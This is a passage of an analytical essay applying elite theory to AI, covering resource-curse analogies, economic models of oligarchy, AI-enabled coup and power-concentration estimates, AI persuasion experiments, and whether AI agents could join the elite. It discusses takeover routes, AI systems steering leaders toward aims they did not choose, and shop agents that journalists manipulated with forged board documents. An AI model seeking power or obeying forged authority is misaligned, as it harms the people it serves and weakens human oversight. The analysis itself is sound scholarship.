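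Some resource-rich autocracies have done far more for their people than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over 8,000 dollars per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by arguing that rulers who feared an uprising bought people off with welfare, even though they did not need the people's taxes.

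Norway is the best-known exception. It already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. In a 2019 study, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship.

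Drago and Laine reply that few states are as well governed as Norway, and that AI would make revolt hopeless by letting rulers detect plots early and send drones against crowds. The point about revolt is plausible, but it concerns rulers' need for soldiers rather than for taxes. The point about good government is less convincing for the United States, which is home to many of the leading AI companies and has been a democracy for much longer than Norway had when it struck oil. Norway is still only a partial test, because its government stopped depending on citizens for some of its revenue but still needed human judges, police and civil servants, any of whom could have objected if it had kept the oil money for itself.

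Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They say the curse will be taking hold when that share looks more like the share of revenue that Norway (about 30 per cent) and Saudi Arabia (75 per cent) get from oil, or that Congo (about a third) gets from mining. But Norway and Congo treat their citizens very differently, even though their shares are nearly the same. A country that has to import its AI would face another problem, since the profits would be made abroad. Its taxpayers could lose their earnings without the government gaining AI profits to tax instead.

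### Workers, and the jobs that agents cannot do

The labour share of income is the part of a country's output that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to owners of capital. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) report in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the labour share has stayed around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, although the international data set they cite starts only in 1950. Some official US measures show a decline since about 2000, long before AI agents existed. If agents replaced most workers, the share would fall towards zero.

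A group's share of national income is an imperfect measure of how much rulers depend on it, because a group with a small share can still be indispensable. In 1978, Iran's government relied largely on oil revenue, but oil workers earned a tiny part of the national income. Their strike that autumn cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring down the Shah.

AI depends on workers, as oil production does. Agents run on chips in data centres, and people build the chip factories, lay the power lines and repair the cooling systems. Robotics is some way behind software. Drago and Laine agree that general-purpose robots look further off than AGI, and expect people to keep earning money from manual work for a while. Most governments also buy their chips from abroad, so they need the cooperation of foreign companies and the states that regulate those companies.

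In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages first rise as machines take over more tasks, because more production depends on each task still done by people. If automation continues, wages collapse before machines can do everything, though they later recover from a sharp fall if a small set of tasks stays beyond the machines. Refusing to work could therefore become more powerful for a time, at least for people who could do the remaining tasks.

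Those people might be few. A government that depended on 5,000 chip engineers and electricians could pay them very well and neglect everybody else, as in the last row of the coalition table. So the continuing need for human labour is a good objection to the claim that elites will need nobody, but it would do little to protect a teacher or an accountant. It would protect more people if the essential workers belonged to large unions and were willing to strike on behalf of others.

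### Customers and the owners who would lose them

Companies also need people who can afford their products. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) models what happens when AI destroys the middle class that used to buy those products. He assumes that the owners of technology, whom he calls oligarchs, hold all the political power, and asks when protecting consumers would be in their own interest.

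The model ranks goods from bare necessities upwards. Everybody buys one unit of each, in that order, until their money runs out. Anyone can make a good by an old method at a cost of c per unit, and this sets the price. For each good, one oligarch also has a modern method that costs only k per unit but needs a fixed number of skilled staff. AI does the work of these staff for almost nothing, so any single oligarch gains by adopting it. But when they all do, skilled workers lose their extra pay and everyone earns the same basic wage, w, so goods that only skilled workers could afford lose their market.

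A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, could bring some of the customers back. If the government pays for it with a tax on profits at rate t, the number of goods with a mass market is:

n = w / (c × (1 − t) + k × t)

The table applies the formula with invented values of w = 100, c = 2 and k = 1, and counts profits per inhabitant.

| Tax on profits | Each person's income | Goods with a mass market | Profit on each good after tax | Total profits after tax |
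|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |
| One-third | 120 | 60 | 0.67 | 40 |
| Two-thirds | 150 | 75 | 0.33 | 25 |

The oligarch who makes good 40, say bread, wants no tax because everyone can afford bread without one. The oligarch who makes good 60, say restaurant meals, wants a one-third tax on profits, the lowest rate at which people can buy those meals. If the restaurant owner alone decided policy, people would get a basic income. But if the government could collect no more than a quarter of profits, only 57 goods would have a mass market, and restaurant meals would not be among them. The restaurant owner might then prefer to ban AI, so that skilled staff would keep their salaries and continue eating out.

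The outcome changes when oligarchs spend money competing to influence politicians. Saint-Paul shows that the policy that maximizes their total profits then wins, which in the table is a tax of zero. Makers of necessities outbid the others, and the result is AI without a basic income. If popular pressure made high taxes on AI profits unavoidable, makers of necessities might pay to block AI instead. Oligarchs who face ruin could also win a ban on AI if they valued staying in business for its own sake as well as for the profits.

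Elites who stand to lose from AI may therefore resist it, but ordinary people can't count on them. The model probably understates popular influence, since its workers have no vote. But it is also optimistic, because AI in the model replaces only skilled staff and everyone can still earn the basic wage. Production in the model always requires some human labour, so it can't describe an economy without any.

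Drago and Laine doubt that owners need mass consumers. A café chain would fail if its customers had no money, but owners of land, energy, chips and robots could sell to one another and spend the proceeds on private projects, such as colonising Mars. Saint-Paul rules this out by assuming that oligarchs are too few for their purchases to support mass production. His assumption is reasonable for bread and restaurant meals, which a thousand billionaires can't consume in large quantities, but much less so for electricity and computer chips, because one owner with enough money could use any amount of them.

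### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without anyone planning it, through a long series of ordinary decisions that are each sensible for whoever makes them. Much of the pressure to make these decisions comes from the competition between companies and between countries that Casas-Klett describes. Students add to this pressure when they don't train for jobs they expect machines to do soon, because employers then depend more on the machines.

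People currently influence government, business and culture in two ways. They do so openly, by voting or boycotting a company, and also without trying, because these systems can't work without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence matters more than most people realise, since no society has ever had to do without it. In culture, for example, ideas that badly harmed the people who held them have tended to die out with their communities, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves might not have that limit.

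Their most useful addition to the argument is that remedies can give the state more power over its citizens. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a basic income, people could eat, but they would depend on the government for their income while it no longer depended on them for revenue. Similarly, a government with the authority to protect people from manipulative AI content would have a great deal of control over what they read.

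Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could end up with much of the power, with ministers and executives approving advice they can no longer assess. That possibility weakens the claim that agents strengthen human elites, although it wouldn't help anyone else.

The obvious objection to this argument is that norms and law can protect people whose cooperation isn't needed. Retired people, for example, can't strike and pay less tax than they did when they worked, yet in most democracies politicians are afraid to cut their pensions, because retired people vote and younger voters expect to be old one day. If everyone were in that position, they might use their votes in the same way. A legislature could also require human judges, human police officers and human approval for the use of force, so that some people could still refuse.

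But a vote counts only because officials announce the true result and soldiers accept it. If a leader could replace both with AI, pensioners' votes would be worth no more than anyone else's. Laws that keep people in important posts therefore help mainly if legislatures pass them before too many of those people have been replaced, and rival countries may pressure legislatures to give way. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

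*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. But that loss of power may itself interrupt the progress. AI companies need enormous investment, which investors provide because they expect sales, and the loss of consumers that Saint-Paul describes could cut off this funding. Mass unemployment might also lead voters to restrict AI while their votes still counted. Either would slow AI progress, but the slowdown could be temporary, since a recession can end and a government can repeal its restrictions.

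### Evidence that replacement has begun

Some evidence from junior office jobs supports the premise that elites will replace people with AI. In April 2025, Drago and Laine predicted that companies would first hire fewer junior staff, without dismissing anyone, then cut whole junior grades, then middle managers, and finally everyone else below the top executives. The executives would go last because they make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a drop in junior hiring that fits the first stage, although economists disagree about whether AI caused it.

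A fall in hiring also doesn't show that workers have lost the power to refuse. Showing that would require cases in which employees walked out and the employer kept operating with agents. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measurements, including the proportion of major business decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. These would help show whether owners were losing control too, but governments don't yet routinely collect such figures.

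There is much less evidence that AI can replace soldiers. Armies use it for surveillance and targeting, but no ruler has yet survived a mutiny by replacing the mutineers with machines. The claim that nothing else would protect people if rulers and owners stopped needing their cooperation rests mostly on evidence from oil states, which is mixed.

The available evidence suggests that rulers still depend on officials. In 2023, the US government began keeping a list of its uses of AI, which soon contained more than 1,000 entries. When Bullock and colleagues examined the list in early 2025, most entries were tools for processing documents, making forecasts or supporting human decisions, and none were agents that did varied and complex work alone. Agents have improved considerably since then, but an organisation with better software may still not act on the results. Bullock and colleagues describe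 a tax department that tried using AI to detect fraud. The system correctly identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for dealing with the results, so its officials responded late and inconsistently.

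## AI companies and governments as rival elites

A ruler who no longer needed soldiers or officials would still need whoever builds and runs the AI. That gives AI companies leverage over governments. But governments can regulate the companies, stop buying from them or take them to court. The people who control AI could therefore be a new elite, a new branch of the existing one, or its subordinates.

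### The coding elite and Mills's command posts

In 2021, before ChatGPT, the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade argued that a "coding elite" had formed around the technology industry. Its members control data and software, while a "cybertariat" of badly paid or unpaid people beneath them produces and cleans the data, sometimes to train the system that will replace them. One of their colleagues objects, in *How is digitization changing work?*, that social scientists are too quick to conclude from the spread of software that coders rule. The essay mentions lorries full of sensors, which feed programs that score the driver's performance. The driver's boss uses the score, and the programmer may never know that the driver exists.

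Mills's idea of command posts helps distinguish two groups within the "coding elite". A few chief executives and controlling owners hold command posts because they make decisions of national consequence, such as who may use a model that can break into computers. Most programmers at AI companies belong to a much larger second stratum. However well paid, they make no such decisions and lose access to their company's models when they leave.

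The second stratum can still be powerful when it acts together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he had his job back. The board had formal authority, but it could not run the company without the people who knew how to build the models. The same threat would be less effective in a company whose AI agents did most of the research.

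Mills also looked for people who moved between hierarchies, as Eisenhower did. Elon Musk led a cost-cutting drive inside the US government in early 2025 while running Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI. Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the world's largest corporations before the AI boom, and OpenAI and Anthropic grew with money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. This suggests that new people have joined an old hierarchy, which Pareto would have called circulation. They would be a new elite in a stronger sense if controlling AI gave them power that didn't depend on corporate law, investors or the state.

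### Money and what it buys

Musk's wealth passed $800 billion in early February 2026, according to The Insider's *The rich get richer*, and the twelve richest Americans together had more than $2 trillion, four times as much as in 2020. In June, Common Dreams' *'Dire for Democracy'* reported that Musk had become the first trillionaire. It also quoted the economist Gabriel Zucman, who calculates that the richest 0.00001 per cent, a few dozen people at most, could buy 14 per cent of everything the United States produces in a year.

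That comparison sets a stock of wealth against a yearly flow of output, so these people could make the purchase only once. They also hold most of their wealth as shares, whose price would fall if they sold them all. And much of Musk's fortune comes from rockets and cars, so it is better evidence of what an AI owner can spend on politics than of what AI has earned him.

Companies control even more money than their founders do. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, that the four companies planned to invest 77 per cent more than the year before, much of it in data centres. This investment gives them influence even without lobbying, because a government that wants the jobs, the tax revenue or a lead over China has reason to ask what the companies want before it makes a rule.

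Spending on lobbying is small compared with spending on elections. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Meta reported more than $24 million. Musk spent over $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Donald Trump. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

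So AI's leaders were paying to defeat one another's candidates. By Dahl's standard, a group can't be a ruling elite on a question that divides it, although its members may agree on others, such as taxes on capital. Money doesn't guarantee a win either. Musk and groups he funded spent about $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2025, and their candidate lost by ten points.

A fight over state laws comes closer to the kind of evidence Dahl asked for. Many technology companies and investors wanted Congress to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban from a budget bill. But in December, Trump signed an executive order that told federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The industry got part of what it wanted from the president after losing in Congress, which fits Mills's ranking of the executive above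 Congress.

Owners and rulers may also be the same people. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *অলিগার্কিদের বিশ্ব আর কতদিন টিকবে?* ("How much longer will the oligarchs' world last?") counts 59 heads of state or government as oligarchs, defined as people with at least $20 million whose wealth and power have merged. Their countries produce about 54 per cent of the world's output. About a fifth of them had wealth first, two-fifths had power first, and the rest built up both together. The count is rough, since it includes Xi Jinping, whose personal wealth nobody outside China can check. If it is roughly right, wealth follows office at least as often as office follows wealth, and a founder with a trillion dollars but no office may be in a weaker position than a president with $20 million.

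### What governments can do to AI companies

To compare the power of governments and AI companies, it helps to look at cases in which they wanted different things.

The clearest American case began in February 2026. The Defense Department insisted that Anthropic allow every lawful military use of its model Claude, and the company refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a designation that threatened its business with defence contractors. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

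The government had shown that it could punish Anthropic and find another supplier, but it had not made the company drop its two restrictions. Both sides drew on rival institutions, as Casas-Klett would predict. The department turned to a competing laboratory, and Anthropic turned to a court. If only one company had built a good enough model, the department would have had to accept its terms or take it over.

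In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. According to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*, Altman said he welcomed a federal framework with consistent requirements, and warned of extremely dystopian results if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. Trump rejected the idea of guardrails. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which no court can enforce. The Associated Press covered the signing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

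This episode is weak evidence about whether the president or the companies are stronger. The president won on paper, but a company can publicly ask for regulation because asking looks responsible and because it expects the request to fail. One national rule would also have spared the companies fifty different state ones. And they had little reason to fear an agreement to police themselves.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, has more leverage because it can demand documents. On 30 September, an official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission broader powers. From August 2026, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and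 order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to have much of a record. They also apply only to what a company sells in Europe, so they would not stop it from training or using a model in California.

Legislators have mostly been asking for powers over AI companies. In November 2026, after Meta's AI chief warned that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to rein in the AI labs and ban artificial superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Her appeal suggests that Congress did not yet control the companies.

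In the United States, AI companies look like the newest part of Mills's corporate hierarchy. The government can badly hurt any one of them, but it would struggle to do without them all. In China, they are closer to subordinates of the government. In November 2020, days after the billionaire Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, the government halted his company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. Ma then largely disappeared from public life.

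### An estimate of who might take control

These cases involve AI that still needs large organisations of people around it. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) considers what might happen with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Its pseudonymous author wrote it for the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*.

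The 23 per cent figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem. If the first has an 80 per cent chance, and the second has a 50 per cent chance given the first, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9 per cent. Solving alignment reduces the danger from AI systems themselves, but it makes this danger possible, because a small group can rule through machines only if the machines obey it.

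The threshold of 25 people is also far stricter than anything in elite theory. Mosca's ruling class numbered thousands, and Mills had hundreds of posts in mind. A world run by 500 executives and ministers would confirm their theories but still fall into the other 77 per cent.

Presidents, prime ministers or dictators take part in most of the outcomes that make up the 23 per cent. Two routes contribute more than any others. In one, an authoritarian state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. According to nonplus, this is because a company trying to take over would first have to overcome its own government, which could notice the threat and is strong enough to block it. Ma's experience is consistent with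 this, although he ran a payments business and had no superintelligence.

A president who misuses AI already commands the army, the police and the prosecutors, and nobody else in the country has more force. Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* also focuses on the state. Ball considers concentration of power the most serious risk in the long run, because states may soon be able to use force and raise revenue without public cooperation. He runs a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies can adapt to advanced AI. He says he speaks only for himself, but an AI company has an obvious interest in people worrying more about governments than about AI companies.

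The second large route, an alliance between a government and an AI company, matters most for elite theory, because rivalry between the two protects other people only while it lasts. A president could offer a company contracts, protection from lawsuits and an end to state regulation in return for a model that follows his orders. They would have to work together to take over, since they would need both the company's engineers and the president's army.

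A small group could also take power slowly, without anything that looks like a coup. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, described one such scenario to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches careers and global risks. In it, elections continue, and the candidate who offers people the most material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. It would be hard to say when such a country stopped being a democracy. Dahl's test might not detect the change, because voters would seldom want anything the oligarchs opposed.

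nonplus says openly that the ranges are wide and that the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are themselves more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose a forgotten step, but small changes in the parts add up. Suppose a route needs four things to go right for the plotter. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the route has a 6 per cent chance of success. At 60 per cent each, it has 13 per cent. Few people could say which of those inputs is better, yet one answer is twice the other.

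Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises precise-looking estimates of AI catastrophe for similar reasons. It recommends examining the pathways and the assumptions behind them, and argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. That advice is a reason not to quote the 23 per cent on its own, but it doesn't count against the underlying analysis, which is organised by pathway. The ranking of the pathways is more reliable than the total because it rests on an argument about who can stop whom. The ranking could still be wrong if a company made progress in secret, or if officials didn't understand what they were seeing until it was too late to act.

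### Why an elite might want a divided public

Elites who have to win elections need public support for what they do. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how they would act as AI makes persuasion cheaper. In the model, a single elite would want the public evenly divided.

The model has two possible policies. The elite can carry out whichever one has majority support, and it decides a tie. It gains a benefit H each time it gets the policy it wants, but its preference may change between periods as circumstances change. It can move public support by x percentage points at a cost c(x), and each extra point costs more than the last because the remaining people are harder to persuade.

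Suppose that getting the policy it wants is worth H = 100 to a government, and that moving opinion by x points costs x²/4. The government wants to build nuclear power stations, and 70 per cent of voters agree, but there is an even chance that next year it will want to cancel them. If it does nothing now, cancelling will mean moving opinion by 20 points, which costs 100, as much as the cancellation is worth. The expected cost is 50. If it instead lowers support to about 63 per cent this year, the cost is 11 now, with an even chance of another 44 next year, for an expected total of 33. The government therefore does better by weakening support for its own policy now, and it keeps its majority in the meantime.

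Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this position never moves opinion away from an even split, and moves it towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper. The result depends on each extra point of opinion change costing more than the last. If every point cost the same, the government would do better to wait until it needed the change. The result also depends on the elite often changing its mind, but many real parties have wanted the same things for decades. "Polarisation" here means only that people are evenly divided, whether or not they dislike each other.

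Kunievsky's second version has two elites that always want opposite policies and take turns in power. An evenly split public is now dangerous for the governing elite, because its rival can shift the majority to its own side at little cost. The governing elite may therefore prefer a majority so large that overturning it would cost the rival more than the rival would gain. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". In the example, the rival will pay for a shift of up to 20 points, so a 70 per cent majority is safe. A government with 65 per cent support could reach that level at a cost of about 6. Competition between the elites would then produce a more united public, though neither values unity for its own sake.

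How large the majority has to be depends on the cost of persuasion. The table keeps H at 100:

| Cost of moving opinion by x points | Largest shift a rival would pay for | Majority that is safe from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| x²/4 | 20 points | 70% |
| x²/16 | 40 points | 90% |
| x²/36 | 60 points | None |

When persuasion is very cheap, even unanimous support can't deter a rival. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, both elites then return to pulling the public towards an even split, so that each can get its way whenever it holds power. A moderate fall in the cost could push opinion either way, depending on where it started.

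All of this is deduced from assumptions, without any data. It seems especially doubtful that opinion stays where the last government left it until somebody pays to move it again, as the model assumes.

### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the cost of persuasion and how long it lasts. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human who argued for it. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

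The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Most of them returned for a second round after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with control |
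|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

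Speed seems to explain most of the difference. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the normal one. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate.

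In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects had largely faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

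That would make Kunievsky's semi-locks harder to build, because an elite would have to keep talking to people to hold their opinions in place, and its rival could be talking to them too. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant one persuader per conversation, so their results can't show what happens when two equally capable systems argue opposite sides to the same voter. The effects might cancel out, or the last system to speak might win the voter over.

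A campaign with a persuasive chatbot still has to get voters to use it. The median policy chat with a paid volunteer lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a party's chatbot for that long without pay. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches varies far more than how persuasive it is. This favours whoever owns the platforms where people already talk, such as a social network or a popular chatbot.

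The canvassers in the study earned £140 an hour, so an AI that does better for pennies could help a small charity more than a rich party, which could always afford canvassers. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had the same AI, its developer could decide which positions the model will argue for. A party can hire another canvassing firm, but if it depends on two or three models and they all decline to make its case, it may have no alternative. If voters come to get much of their political information from chatbots, control of the leading models would itself be a command post that politicians would have to take into account.

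### Whether competition keeps power dispersed

The case against these worries is that many powerful parties can block one another. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* treats the danger as serious but begins by describing how widely power is still spread. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1 per cent. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and global income inequality is falling.

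The AI industry is competitive. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another in capability, and that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable. A company in that position can't charge what it likes or dictate terms to a government that has two other suppliers. It would also lose users to its rivals if it slanted its chatbot's politics too obviously. Competition weakened Anthropic against the state in the dispute over military use, but it would also weaken any company that tried to govern through its model.

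Cotra worries that this closeness might not last through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Suppose one company is three months ahead when its systems begin to make research ten times faster. By the time the runner-up reaches the same point, the leader will have done work that would have taken thirty months at the old speed. A lead that customers now barely notice could become large enough to matter in a war. How likely this is depends on whether research can speed up that much. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and a company can't increase its chip supply tenfold in three months. Rivals can also narrow the lead by hiring away staff or stealing the model.

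Competition could also end by agreement. In September 2026 Altman and Musk backed the main argument of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies should pace the development of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. Altman added that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption from competition law. A slower race might well be safer, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals for good reason. Companies that learn to coordinate on safety could later coordinate on prices or on which politicians to support. Outside auditors with a right to see what the companies agreed would reduce that risk.

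A government might also end the competition by merging the laboratories into one national project, either to keep AI safe or to beat a foreign rival. Dissatisfied customers would then have no domestic competitor to turn to. The merger would also put the best models under the head of government, the person most often at the centre of the routes to rule by a few that nonplus describes.

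## Whether an AI agent can be a member of the elite

A president or a company can rule through AI models only while the models obey. If a model stopped obeying, or if its owners came to depend on its judgement, it might look less like something an elite owns and more like a member of the elite. Elites are usually defined as people whose positions let them affect major outcomes regularly and substantially. This definition can't settle whether such a model would be a member, because it excludes machines simply by using the word "people", and without that word it would be too broad. It would include the monsoon, for example, which affects India's economy every year but which nobody considers part of the Indian elite.

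### Four criteria

A better test has to tell a holder of power apart from a force of nature or a tool. Four criteria do this fairly well:

- Effect: it regularly and substantially affects major political or economic outcomes.
- Control: it has resources, such as money, computers or soldiers, that others can't simply withdraw.
- Own ends: it pursues aims that no principal has set for it. (A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for.)
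- Recognition: other elites treat it as a party they have to bargain with.

Something can meet one of these criteria without the others. For example, a lottery winner controls her money but changes nothing of national importance, and a government in exile may have recognition but little else.

An agent can have its own ends without having chosen them all. An admiral got many of his from his parents and his naval college. Whether ends are an agent's own depends on whether a principal can change them by giving a new instruction, and whether the agent would keep pursuing them if the principal objected. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a set of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. The system can represent its surroundings, have goals, form expectations, make decisions, plan, learn, and do all this without outside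 control. A robot vacuum cleaner has a little of several of these capacities. Today's AI agents have far more, but people still mostly set their goals, and the agents choose the steps. Freedom to choose the steps can matter a great deal, as when officials obstruct a minister, but it isn't the same as having one's own ends.

Casas-Klett judges AI elite agency by whether a system decides and acts for itself and can gather power, not by whether anybody could take that power back.

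### The criteria applied to hard cases

| Case | Effect | Control | Own ends | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large corporation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Ibrahim Pasha, a sultan's chief minister | Yes | Only while the sultan allowed it | Yes | Yes |
| A share-trading program | Rarely, on its own | No | No | No |
| Tang Yu, NetDragon's "AI chief executive" | Not shown | No | No | No |
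| Diella, Albania's AI minister | Not shown | No | No | No |
| Claude as a shopkeeper | No | No | No | Only from customers |

A corporation is the nearest thing we have to a non-human member of the elite. It owns property, outlives its founders and bargains with governments. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have pointed out that it can even reach decisions most of its directors oppose. Suppose a company will close a factory only if the factory loses money and another plant could supply its customers. Three directors vote on each condition separately. Ana thinks both conditions hold, Ben thinks only that the factory loses money, and Carla thinks only that another plant could take over. Each condition gets two votes, so the company closes the factory, although Ben and Carla would have kept it open.

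Chai and Railton accept that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. Elite theorists have still treated a corporation's directors, rather than the corporation, as members of the elite. This makes sense while the directors can change the board's voting rule or reverse the result of a vote. If AI systems replaced the directors and no human could overrule them, no humans would control the corporation, so theorists could not identify its elite in this way.

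Ibrahim Pasha shows that control can't be a strict requirement. He became chief minister of the Ottoman sultan Suleiman in 1523, and in that role he commanded armies, negotiated with foreign envoys and told some of them that he ran the empire. But he had entered the sultan's household as a slave, and in 1536 Suleiman had him killed and took his fortune. Any useful definition of the Ottoman elite would include Ibrahim, even though he depended on one man's favour. Many members of modern elites are dependent in a milder way, since a board can dismiss a chief executive and a president can dismiss a general.

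An agent is a member of the elite if it affects outcomes in pursuit of its own ends, and control determines how secure its membership is. Recognition is mainly evidence of membership, because someone who holds power behind the scenes may prefer to go unnoticed. In one respect, this makes it easier for an AI to qualify. If a president consulted a model about everything and it steered him towards aims he hadn't chosen, the model would be in Ibrahim's position even if the president could switch it off at any moment.

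Trading programs place a large share of the orders on the world's stock exchanges, so together they constantly affect prices. A single program rarely has a wider effect, except by accident. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital made millions of unwanted trades and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The loss crippled the firm, and a rival soon bought it. But the program had no power over the firm or the market, because the losses were accidental and Knight's staff stopped it the same morning.

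In August 2022, NetDragon named Tang Yu, an AI system, "rotating" chief executive of its main subsidiary. The company said Tang Yu would speed up work, help manage risk and supply data for decisions, which are functions of management software. NetDragon's human directors kept their posts and could end the appointment at any time.

Albania went further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would be his minister for public procurement. Until then, Diella had been a virtual assistant that helped people get documents from a government website. Rama hoped that a machine that couldn't take bribes would clean up the award of public contracts. However, the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so the legal authority stayed with a human. Even if Diella came to score every bid, somebody would have to write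 the scoring rules, and an official could use those rules to favour a company.

Claude has made small but real business decisions. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put it in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. Later versions did better, but when *The Wall Street Journal* tried something similar, journalists used forged board documents to get the agents to give the stock away. A human manager might also fall for a forgery, but the agents stopped trying to make a profit as soon as somebody who seemed to be in charge told them to, which suggests that profit had never been their own goal.

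### Why AI power need not mean human powerlessness

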